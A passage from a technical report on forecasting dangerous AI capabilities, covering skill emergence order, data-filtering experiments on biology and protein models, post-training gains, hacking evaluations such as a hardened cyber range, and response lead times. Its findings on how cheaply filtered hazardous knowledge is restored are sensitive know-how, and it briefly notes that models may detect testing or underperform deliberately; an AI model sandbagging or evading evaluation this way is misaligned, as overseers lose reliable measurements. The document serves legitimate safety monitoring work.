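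Models learned skills in a similar order even when they came from different developers and had different training data. Copying came first, followed by simple text operations, finding facts in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and basic world knowledge came next, and arithmetic with several steps came last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. A correlation of 0.81 means that two models agree on the order of about four in five pairs of skills. Agreement fell substantially when the researchers instead counted a skill as learned at a fixed share of each model's own best score, so a monitor should use the same absolute threshold for every model.

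Combined skills usually appeared after their parts, but not reliably enough to use the parts as a safety check. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 cases before both. A developer who assumed that a model couldn't have a combined skill until it had passed a test of each part would have been wrong in 29 percent of cases.

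The researchers also predicted the training curves of combined skills from the model's internal activity. They recorded the activity while a model did each task correctly, then estimated each combined skill's curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The estimates were typically off by 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. They don't forecast future skills, because recording the activity requires a model that can already do the task at least some of the time, and the estimate for each checkpoint uses the other tasks' scores at that same checkpoint.

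Liu and colleagues suggest using the order to check whether a model is developing ahead of or behind schedule. That seems practical, because the tasks are harmless and easy to score automatically. If a new model reaches multi-step arithmetic after half the usual amount of data, the developer has a good reason to run the more expensive hazard tests earlier. However, the order doesn't predict how long the next skill will take. None of the 91 tasks was hazardous, so nobody yet knows where a skill such as planning a cyberattack would fall in the order.

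### Finding a precursor for a hazardous skill

To use Howe's method, a developer needs a clearly defined skill, a known precursor and a set of blocked runs to measure false alarms. Blocked runs add to the cost, and the developer of a frontier model usually has only one full-size run. The developer would have to use small blocked models instead of large ones, and given the failures above, there is little reason to expect a threshold to transfer unchanged.

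Finding the precursor is much harder. Barez and colleagues describe two other cases in which a circuit formed before the ability it supports. In one, attention to grammatical structure appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing it delayed the improvement. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was still on a plateau. Like copying, these are basic language abilities, and researchers could identify the circuits because they could study models that already had the abilities.

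If no model has a hazardous skill yet, researchers have no circuit for that skill to analyze. They could study the first model that gains the skill and look for a precursor in its earlier checkpoints, but that would help only with later models. They could also look for precursors of harmless skills with a similar structure. But a skill such as carrying out a cyberattack probably draws on many circuits that also serve ordinary programming, and these could set off a false alarm, as the previous-token head did in Howe's misleading language. For most hazardous capabilities, researchers haven't identified any circuit that a developer could monitor.

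## When the added data concerns the hazard itself

Developers may know which documents would teach a model a hazardous skill even if they can't identify the circuit behind it. They could then track the amount of relevant text instead of the total number of tokens. For example, virology papers might make up a thousandth of a training set but supply most of a model's knowledge of viruses, while doubling the amount of general web text might add little.

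### What a token count leaves out

The amount of specialized text that a model sees can grow in several ways:

specialized tokens seen = share of the mixture × total tokens = distinct specialized tokens × number of passes

Suppose a training set has 1,000 billion tokens, including 1 billion tokens of specialized text that the model reads once. The table shows four ways to change the training set. The last column gives how often each specialized fact appears per token of training, relative to the original set, assuming any new specialized text covers new facts.

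| Change | Total tokens | Specialized tokens seen | Share | Relative frequency of each fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 billion | 1 billion | 0.10% | 1 |
| Twice as much of everything | 2,000 billion | 2 billion | 0.10% | 0.5 |
| Twice as much general text | 1,999 billion | 1 billion | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| Second pass over the specialized text | 1,001 billion | 2 billion | 0.20% | 2 |
| Another 1 billion tokens of specialized text | 1,001 billion | 2 billion | 0.20% | 1 |

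The last two changes increase the total number of tokens by only 0.1 percent, so any skill they produced would look like a sudden jump on a plot against total tokens.

Counting specialized tokens still treats them all as equally useful. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly biology text, and scoring each token's influence on a biosecurity knowledge test. Leaving out tokens chosen by these scores raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for randomly chosen tokens.

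### Thresholds in the share of the mixture

A model can also learn almost nothing from specialized text until that text's share of the training mixture passes a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, generated biographies of fictional people and mixed them into web text. Each biography had five random facts, such as a birth date and an employer, which a model could learn only by memorizing.

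Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies, recalled almost none of the facts in them when biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the mixture. Recall began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. Models with 410 million parameters, trained with four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at a 30 percent share and about 80 percent of the facts at a 40 percent share. The jump also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so the scoring rule didn't create it. A simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line, showed the same pattern.

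Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 percent of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model trained for 16 times as long saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The threshold therefore depends on how common the facts are compared with everything else the model could learn, unlike the critical dataset size in grokking.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. Suppose a model can store M units of information, and its loss on web text is C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text lowers that loss by about A·α·M^(−α−1). One unit spent on the biographies lowers their loss by p, the frequency of each fact within the biographies. If biographies make up a share r of the mixture, learning them is worthwhile only when

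r·p > (1 − r)·A·α·M^(−α−1)

Below this point, the model does better when it uses all its capacity for web text. Larger models have already learned its most valuable parts, so they learn rarer facts next. For small r, the critical share is proportional to 1/(p·M^(α+1)).

To test this, the researchers varied how often different biographies appeared. The frequency at which a fact had to appear for a model to learn it was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the 1.28 that the theory predicted. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. If a 1-billion-parameter model needed a share of 1 percent, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 0.07 percent. A developer who tested the smaller model with shares up to 0.5 percent would see no effect, and could miss that the larger model would learn the same material at 0.1 percent.

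More variety can even reduce what a model learns. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. With the biographies' share of the training mixture held fixed, keeping only a quarter of them and repeating those more often raised recall to 24 percent, apparently of the full set, which would mean the model had learned nearly everything it saw. Keeping 56 percent raised recall to 40 percent, but keeping 62.5 percent brought it back to almost zero. The wording mattered too. On real biographies from Wikipedia, adding short restatements of the main facts increased the number of facts learned up to 20-fold, with the overall share unchanged.

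Real subjects are less uniform than these biographies. Some facts about viruses appear on thousands of web pages and others in a single paper, so scores on a broad test may rise gradually as individual facts pass their thresholds.

### Removing hazardous text from pretraining

Filtering experiments instead remove the relevant text from the training data and measure the effect on the model's knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One used unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialized biology vocabulary, which eliminated about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9 percent in the final stage. They then tested both models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to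 biological threats.

On questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, the filtered model scored 35 percent and the unfiltered one 43 percent. When the models judged each answer without seeing the others, they scored 24 and 36 percent, respectively, and guessing gives 25 percent. Their average scores on general tests differed by only half a percentage point. Since both models trained on the same number of tokens, a prediction based only on total tokens would have given them the same biology score.

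The effect of filtering seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a hazardous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest models, removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute to about a thirtieth, and removing individual medical tokens was equivalent to cutting it to about a seven-thousandth.

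In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their specialized data covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and was 1 percent the size of the general data. They suggest that small models improve on specialized text mostly by getting better at language in general, which filtering doesn't prevent, while larger models have more left to learn from the specialized text itself. If so, experiments on small models will understate how much the hazardous data matters.

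Partial filtering may achieve much less. When Roland and colleagues removed only half of the specialized text from the training data of an 800-million-parameter model, its loss on the filtered subjects matched the unfiltered model's loss 85 percent of the way through training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss, trained with a reduced amount of biology data, still did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would suggest. The comparison was with o4-mini, which had similar general scores but did not have the same reduction in biology data, and the two models probably differed in other ways.

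### Adding the text back

Fine-tuning a filtered model on the kind of text that was filtered out gives a rough learning curve for the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with up to 305 million tokens of biology papers, in two passes. They emphasize that the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 305 million tokens. That is less than 0.06 percent of the 550 billion tokens in the original training data.

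In one control experiment, fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text in the same way left their scores on the biology questions unchanged, so extra training alone did not explain the recovery. In another, practice on unrelated multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 points, leaving a gap of almost 10 points between them. The filtered model therefore lacked knowledge, and unfamiliarity with the test format explained little of its low score.

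The curve still doesn't show what the same text would do during pretraining. In fine-tuning, almost every token concerns the subject, while in pretraining the same tokens might make up a tiny fraction of the mixture. Results from Gu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn facts from concentrated data that it would not learn if they were spread through a much larger dataset. A developer who used the fine-tuning curve to decide how much specialized text is safe in pretraining would therefore probably set the limit too low. That is less dangerous than setting it too high, but it could lead the developer to remove data that would have done no harm.

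### Models of proteins and DNA

Biological sequence models are trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of text. They learn to predict missing or upcoming parts of a sequence, and researchers use them for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of several open models have excluded viral sequences from the training data to reduce the risk of misuse.

Maiwald and colleagues ran the closest thing so far to a staged-data experiment on a hazardous subject. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded progressively broader sets of viral proteins, each containing the narrower ones. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens. Filtering left the loss on non-viral proteins almost unchanged, within 0.008 nats.

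In models with 650 million parameters, excluding only proteins from viruses that infect humans (about 0.11 percent of the database) raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. Excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent of the database) raised it by 0.161 nats. The broader filter removed 42 times as many entries but had only 1.6 times the effect. Much of the effect came from a single family of viruses, the one the unfiltered models predicted best. The number of excluded sequences was therefore a poor predictor of how much ability the models lost.

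Larger models again lost more performance on viral proteins when trained without them. From the smallest model to the largest, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data, but only by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both groups. The researchers trained each model with only one seed, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

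Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored average performance at every model size within 1.4 billion tokens, or about 0.4 percent of the pretraining budget. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost less than 80 dollars even for the largest model. The two smallest models had already recovered by the first test, so the experiment couldn't show how their recovery progressed. A developer who adds data in stages would need to test earlier and more often to see when a skill returns.

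The largest models improved faster per step of fine-tuning, but they started further behind and needed more tokens to catch up. The number of tokens needed, as a share of pretraining tokens, grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell. The difference may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, which lowers the share, while all the protein models had the same amount.

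Results for a DNA model are similar but harder to interpret. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viral sequences. Evo 2's developers had trained it without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation between the model's predictions and measured mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164. Nobody has trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 with the viral data included, so it isn't clear how much of the ability lost by leaving it out was restored by fine-tuning.

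The researchers also tested whether the model could learn about one group of viruses from data on another. Fine-tuning on some species quickly improved its performance on a related species they had held back. The benefit was much weaker between genera, which are broader groups, and was not significant in one of two cases. Excluding some viral families from the protein models' data also had little effect on predictions for the others. Anyone monitoring protein and DNA models would therefore have to track how closely new data relates to each hazard, because the total amount of viral data could grow without much effect on performance for the group that matters.

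### Controlling access to biological data

If these models need specialized sequences, restricting access to those sequences could slow the spread of hazardous abilities. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each type is expected to contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model trained on it. It also outlines rules for newly created data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

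The weak transfer between viral families supports this approach, since open data on one family would be a poor substitute for restricted data on another. But for the same reason, controls on one family would do little to limit abilities involving the rest. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant protein data is already public, so new rules would mainly help with data not yet published. A classification could still help with monitoring, because it would give developers a common way to record how much data at each level a model was trained on.

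### Adding data in measured steps

These studies suggest a way to forecast the effect of hazardous data before a large run. Suppose a developer plans to include some specialized biology text. The developer could train four branches from one checkpoint, using none, half, all and twice the planned amount. General text would make up the difference, so every branch trains on the same number of tokens. After lowering the learning rate in each branch, the developer would test general ability and knowledge of the hazardous subject.

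The design could show whether the specialized text affects the score and roughly how much text is needed before the score starts to rise. If the score passes a chosen limit at twice the planned amount but not at the planned amount, the developer has some margin, though less than a factor of two. The branch without added text shows how much of any improvement comes from further general training. This method uses the kind of documents that would appear in pretraining, whereas the emergence laws described earlier rely on worked examples of a task.

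Detecting the effect of a small addition of data requires a test with many questions. The unfiltered and filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues differed by about 7.6 points on 868 multiple-choice questions. If the data were added in four steps with equal effects, each step would raise the score by 1.9 points. The difference between two independent tests of that length has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The test would need about 5,300 questions for a 1.9-point increase to equal two standard errors, and a longer test wouldn't remove the variation between training runs. In the same study, four combinations of stricter and looser filters gave scores between 34 and 37 percent, and the stricter filters did not consistently give lower scores.

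The order of training is another complication. If a developer adds each batch to the same model in turn, the later scores also reflect longer training and possibly forgetting. Training separate copies of the model avoids this, but the specialized text still arrives late, when it may affect the model differently than if it had been mixed in from the start. Roland and colleagues found only small differences between mixing the text in and adding it afterward, but they used a small share of specialized text and mostly measured loss. They expect the results could differ more with a larger share or repeated passes.

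A stronger model may learn from a paper that a weaker one can barely use, and Gu and colleagues' threshold falls as models grow. The developer would therefore have to vary model size as well as the amount of specialized text. Testing four amounts at three model sizes, with three seeds each, would require 36 runs, and the full-size model would still lie outside the tested range. Harmless data can also improve a model's performance on viruses. *ViroBench* (2026) found that training on DNA from many species helped models capture patterns in viral genomes more than making the models larger did. In the largest protein model trained without viral sequences, further training on measurements from non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so it remained ahead.

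The initial training data may not be free of hazardous material, either. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents. Hazardous facts can likewise appear in documents that a filter classes as general. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) illustrates how hard it is to decide what to remove. One of its filters removes only biology articles from Wikipedia, while a stricter one also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. A developer who can't identify all the relevant text is adding measured amounts of it to an unknown starting amount.

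As with the emergence laws, running the experiment on the real hazard would create that hazard, so the developer would probably use a substitute such as medicine or a rare programming language. A substitute can show how specialized data generally interacts with scale, but not how much text a particular hazardous skill requires.

### Knowledge and the ability to cause harm

Even if the added text clearly improved a model's score, this would mostly show that the model had learned facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the full biology test, against 25 percent for random guessing. Three other models could all answer the same third or so of the questions without seeing the question. The researchers excluded those questions from their main multiple-choice score, but someone monitoring models with the original test might mistake better guessing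 for hazardous knowledge.

A low score can also mislead. When O'Brien and colleagues put a summary of the relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions that depended on it. A model with a search tool might therefore be able to use information it never learned, although its user could often find the same information directly. Testing with and without reference material would separate what a model has learned from what it can do with information it is given.

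Neither version measures whether someone could carry out a harmful project, which could also depend on planning, practical laboratory skill, access to materials and the ability to fix unexpected problems. O'Brien and colleagues describe their questions as a proxy for knowledge related to biological threats, and say that actual biorisk capabilities may require tool use and other advanced abilities. The link between test results and actual risk is even weaker for sequence models. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet translates a change in loss or correlation into a level of biological risk. A developer could therefore measure each step of a model's recovery without knowing when the model became dangerous.

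## Capability gains that do not come from more pretraining data

Much of a model's ability comes from work done after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, agent software, inference-time compute and better elicitation can each raise a model's score without more pretraining data. A developer who has counted every hazardous document in the training set can therefore still misjudge the model.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

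In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published results that isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. DeepSeek took a pretrained base model and applied only reinforcement learning, using problems whose answers a program could check. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The amount of pretraining data was the same for all three scores.

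Tests of hazardous skills rarely isolate the cause of an improvement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "The Last Ones," a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint of the same model did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Further reinforcement learning could explain the improvement, but the cause isn't public, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 37 percent of the time. The later checkpoint also completed an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had passed, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

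Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can also make a skill measurable earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of industry practice, likewise warns that benchmarking an early-stage model before fine-tuning may not be informative.

### Software, computing budgets and elicitation

A language model only produces text, so to act on a computer it needs agent software (also called a scaffold or harness) that runs its commands and returns the results. In 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. Only Claude Mythos completed the attack, but a cheap harness then closed the gap, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk, and recommends judging the model, harness,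 tools and degree of autonomy together. That is difficult for a developer, since other people can write a better harness after the model's release.

More computation at the time of use can mean longer reasoning, more turns or more attempts. DeepSeek's vote over 64 answers, for example, added almost 16 points. The limit testers set on this computation can also change how two models compare. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a software exploitation task on which raising the limit from 300 to 600 turns narrowed the gap between two models.

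Elicitation draws on all of these methods without changing the model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it can matter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of them with a simple agent, while the best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2 percent. Such agents often use more computation and have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying.

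Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after the research group upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026. The group retested key models, and its main chart now shows only results from the new version.

### Forecasting without the amount of data

If these sources of gain keep contributing at a similar rate, a forecaster may not need to separate them. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods, each of which starts from either a model's release date or its pretraining compute. None uses the amount of training data directly. For models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size, the researchers used the least compute that would give the same loss under the Hoffmann formula.

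From either starting point, a forecast can take three routes to a benchmark score. It can use an S-shaped curve directly, or first predict one of two measures of general ability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The other is a single number, called PC-1, that summarizes a model's scores on several benchmarks. The route from date through Elo has two equations:

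Elo = c·date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g·Elo + h)))

The constants c and d come only from frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. The constants g and h come from all the models, on the assumption that the link between general ability and a particular score is the same for frontier models as for others.

The researchers tested the methods on 38 past models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

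| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date may predict performance well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then performance from Elo, since release dates and Elo scores were public for almost every frontier model. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors above give little evidence about how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

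### The predictions for early 2026

They made predictions for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a set of hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (a set of AI research tasks on which a human expert scores 1). The low-elicitation forecasts assume a simple agent limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, while the high-elicitation forecasts also use the best public results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Nearest published result |
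|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% (best score as of February 2026) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 89% (Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | no clear public result |

On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast, for elaborate agents, was about 6 points too high, and the low forecast, for simple agents, was far too low. In 2025 an agent of about 100 lines of code solved 65 percent of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about 70 percent for most elaborate agents. Epoch AI measured 77 percent for Anthropic's November 2025 model with a simple agent, although it used higher token limits than the forecast. The expected 33-point gap between simple and elaborate agents had mostly closed. A likely reason is that developers had trained their models to work as agents, so the models needed less help from the software.

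The benchmark had also lost much of its value by then. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved only the others would score about 84 percent. The forecast of 87 percent was therefore above what programming skill alone was likely to achieve.

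Contamination inflated the scores as well. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. More pretraining data can therefore raise the score without making the model a better programmer. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed a top score of 97 percent. If that result covers all 500 problems, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones, which would be hard to explain without some memory of the solutions. The top score passed 90 percent within the forecasters' 95 percent range, October 2025 to September 2027, but this only weakly supports the forecast because part of the rise may be memorization.

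A replacement benchmark may not stay useful for long either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

The Cybench forecast, the most relevant to safety, was about 23 points too low even with high elicitation. The forecasters expected a score of 90 percent in December 2026, with a 95 percent range that began in April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before that range began, and reports that it scored 100 percent on single attempts. However, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* gives that model's result as the share of challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts. A model that solves each challenge 15 percent of the time would score over 99 percent on that measure. Anthropic also used its own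 test setup, so the comparison with the forecast is approximate.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they didn't account for models using much more computation to reason. RE-Bench results can't show how good the method is, because its forecast range for reaching the expert score, August 2025 to May 2033, is consistent with almost any outcome.

### A hardened network and three models

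In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of AISI, which designed the test, said the institute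 had expected the network to hold for much longer.

In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models had to obtain the stored password hash of an administrator in the research part of the company's network. They started from a computer with network access but no company account, and received only the goal. The defenses included separate workstations for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on individual machines.

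Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off.
- Neither people nor AI systems responded to alarms.
- A Windows feature that protects credentials was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The security updates dated from before September 2026.
- A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced outward.

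The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or outdated systems. Some of these differences could help an attacker and others could hinder one. Zorz adds that better agent software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results, so the test doesn't show the most they can do.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgment that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

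Going from no successes to only successes overstates how sudden the change was, because Zero Energy gives no credit for partial progress. The security company Irregular tested the older models on tasks of varying difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on long attack scenarios rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On the easiest tasks involving real software and hardware, it rose from 14 to 63 percent. Neither model solved a task in the hardest category.

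The timing would have been hard to predict even from these scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. A forecaster extrapolating from that difference would have expected the next gain to be small too.

### Why the change can't be traced to data

Between two releases, a developer may change the model's size, pretraining data, reinforcement learning and use of tools at once. Most frontier developers no longer publish even the amount of training compute. An outside tester therefore can't tell from the change in score alone which of these caused it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skills increasingly arise as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If so, the hazard could grow even if the amount of hacking text in the training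 data stays the same.

Publishing the recipe would help, but it wouldn't always give a single answer. Suppose a developer doubles the data and also improves the reinforcement learning, with these invented success rates:

| | Old reinforcement learning | New reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10% | 20% |
| Twice the data | 15% | 60% |

The success rate rises by 50 points, from 10% for the old release to 60% for the new one. If the developer makes the changes one at a time and starts with the data, the data adds 5 points and the reinforcement learning adds 45. If the developer starts with the reinforcement learning, it adds 10 points and the data adds 40. Both accounts are correct, and they differ because each change makes the other more effective. Outsiders see only the success rates of the two releases. The developer could train small models to test each change alone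 and both together, but the changes might interact differently at full size.

Models may also detect that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability, and either would make any curve built from their scores less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum expects that developers will have to consider capabilities that undermine the reliability of tests.

### What to hold fixed and what to retest

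To measure the effect of pretraining data, a monitor has to give every checkpoint the same post-training, test questions, prompts, tools, agent software, number of attempts, and token and time limits. Safeguards should be either off in every test or on in every test, because a refusal can produce the same score as a lack of skill.

A fixed test setup can become too limited to show what newer models can do. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost 168 dollars. The fastest run cost about 50 dollars, which suggests roughly 22 million tokens if the cost per token was similar. Under the 2-million-token limit from the 2025 forecasts, even the fastest run would probably have counted as a failure. A fixed series of tests still shows the trend, but a monitor also needs a second series, run with the best agent software and largest budget a realistic attacker could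 afford, to better estimate the present danger.

When the agent software changes, the monitor should test the latest checkpoint with both the old and the new version. Suppose a checkpoint scores 12 percent with the old software and 30 percent with the new, and the next checkpoint scores 34 percent with the new software. Of the 22-point rise, only 4 points came with further training. If the first checkpoint had been tested only with the old software, the developer could credit the whole rise to the added data.

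After adopting a new reinforcement learning recipe, the developer should apply it to some earlier checkpoints, repeat the hazard tests, and refit any relation between pretraining loss and task score. Failures under the old recipe are no longer evidence that those checkpoints lack the skill. New tools or a larger computing budget also require a new round of hazard tests, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

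When a model passes a test every time, the monitor needs a harder one, and should give both tests to some of the same models so that the two series of results overlap. Time and cost can still show progress on the old test. Both Astra models passed Zero Energy every time, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost from 429 to 168 dollars. Developers should also retest released models when much better agent software appears, because users can combine an old model with the new software.

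## From a warning to a decision

A warning is in time if the developer can finish responding before the capability arrives:

lead > time to test + time to confirm + time to decide + time to add safeguards

Suppose the tests take 3 days, confirming the result takes 7, deciding what to do takes 4 and strengthening security takes 28. The developer then needs a lead of more than 42 days. The 28 days match a limit in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers to adapt from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Under this policy, a developer must halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting its tests that its security matches the model's capabilities.

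The deadline for a warning depends on how severe the capability is. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a capability rated High requires safeguards before release, but one rated Critical requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A warning of a Critical capability therefore has to come before the training run produces it.

### Converting leads into days

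Suppose a capability would appear on day 60 of a training run that uses the same amount of compute every day. The table applies three leads from earlier sections to this run.

| Source of the warning | Day of warning | Lead | Compared with the 42 days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuning forecasts, at about a quarter of the compute | 15 | 45 days | 3 days to spare |
| Weakest successful fine-tuning forecast, at about half the compute | 32 | 28 days | 14 days short |
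| Precursor inside the model, at 84 percent of the time to arrival | 51 | 9 days | 33 days short |

A developer can use shorter leads by pausing the run. If it pauses as soon as it has decided to act, only the first 14 days of the response have to fit into the lead. The day-32 warning is then early enough, but the day-51 warning still comes five days too late. To act on that warning in time, the developer would have to pause before confirming the result, and would lose days of training whenever the alarm was false.

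Faster training leaves less time between the warning and the capability, but the developer still needs just as long to respond. With twice the computing power, the capability would arrive on day 30, and a warning at a quarter of the compute needed to reach it would leave 22.5 days instead of 45. If a run reaches the capability in fewer than 42 days, no warning during the run would leave enough time to respond unless the developer paused training. It would then have to rely on tests of earlier or smaller models done before the run.

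The table is also optimistic because it assumes that training never slows down or restarts, that the model's size stays fixed, and that the developer tests continuously and gets the results at once. It also assumes that the capability comes from pretraining, although reinforcement learning or better agent software could make it appear sooner.

Nobody has shown any of these leads for a hazardous capability in a frontier model. Snell and colleagues measured the fine-tuning leads on academic tests of open models, and the 84 percent figure comes from Howe's work on small transformers learning to copy.

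### How far apart the tests can be

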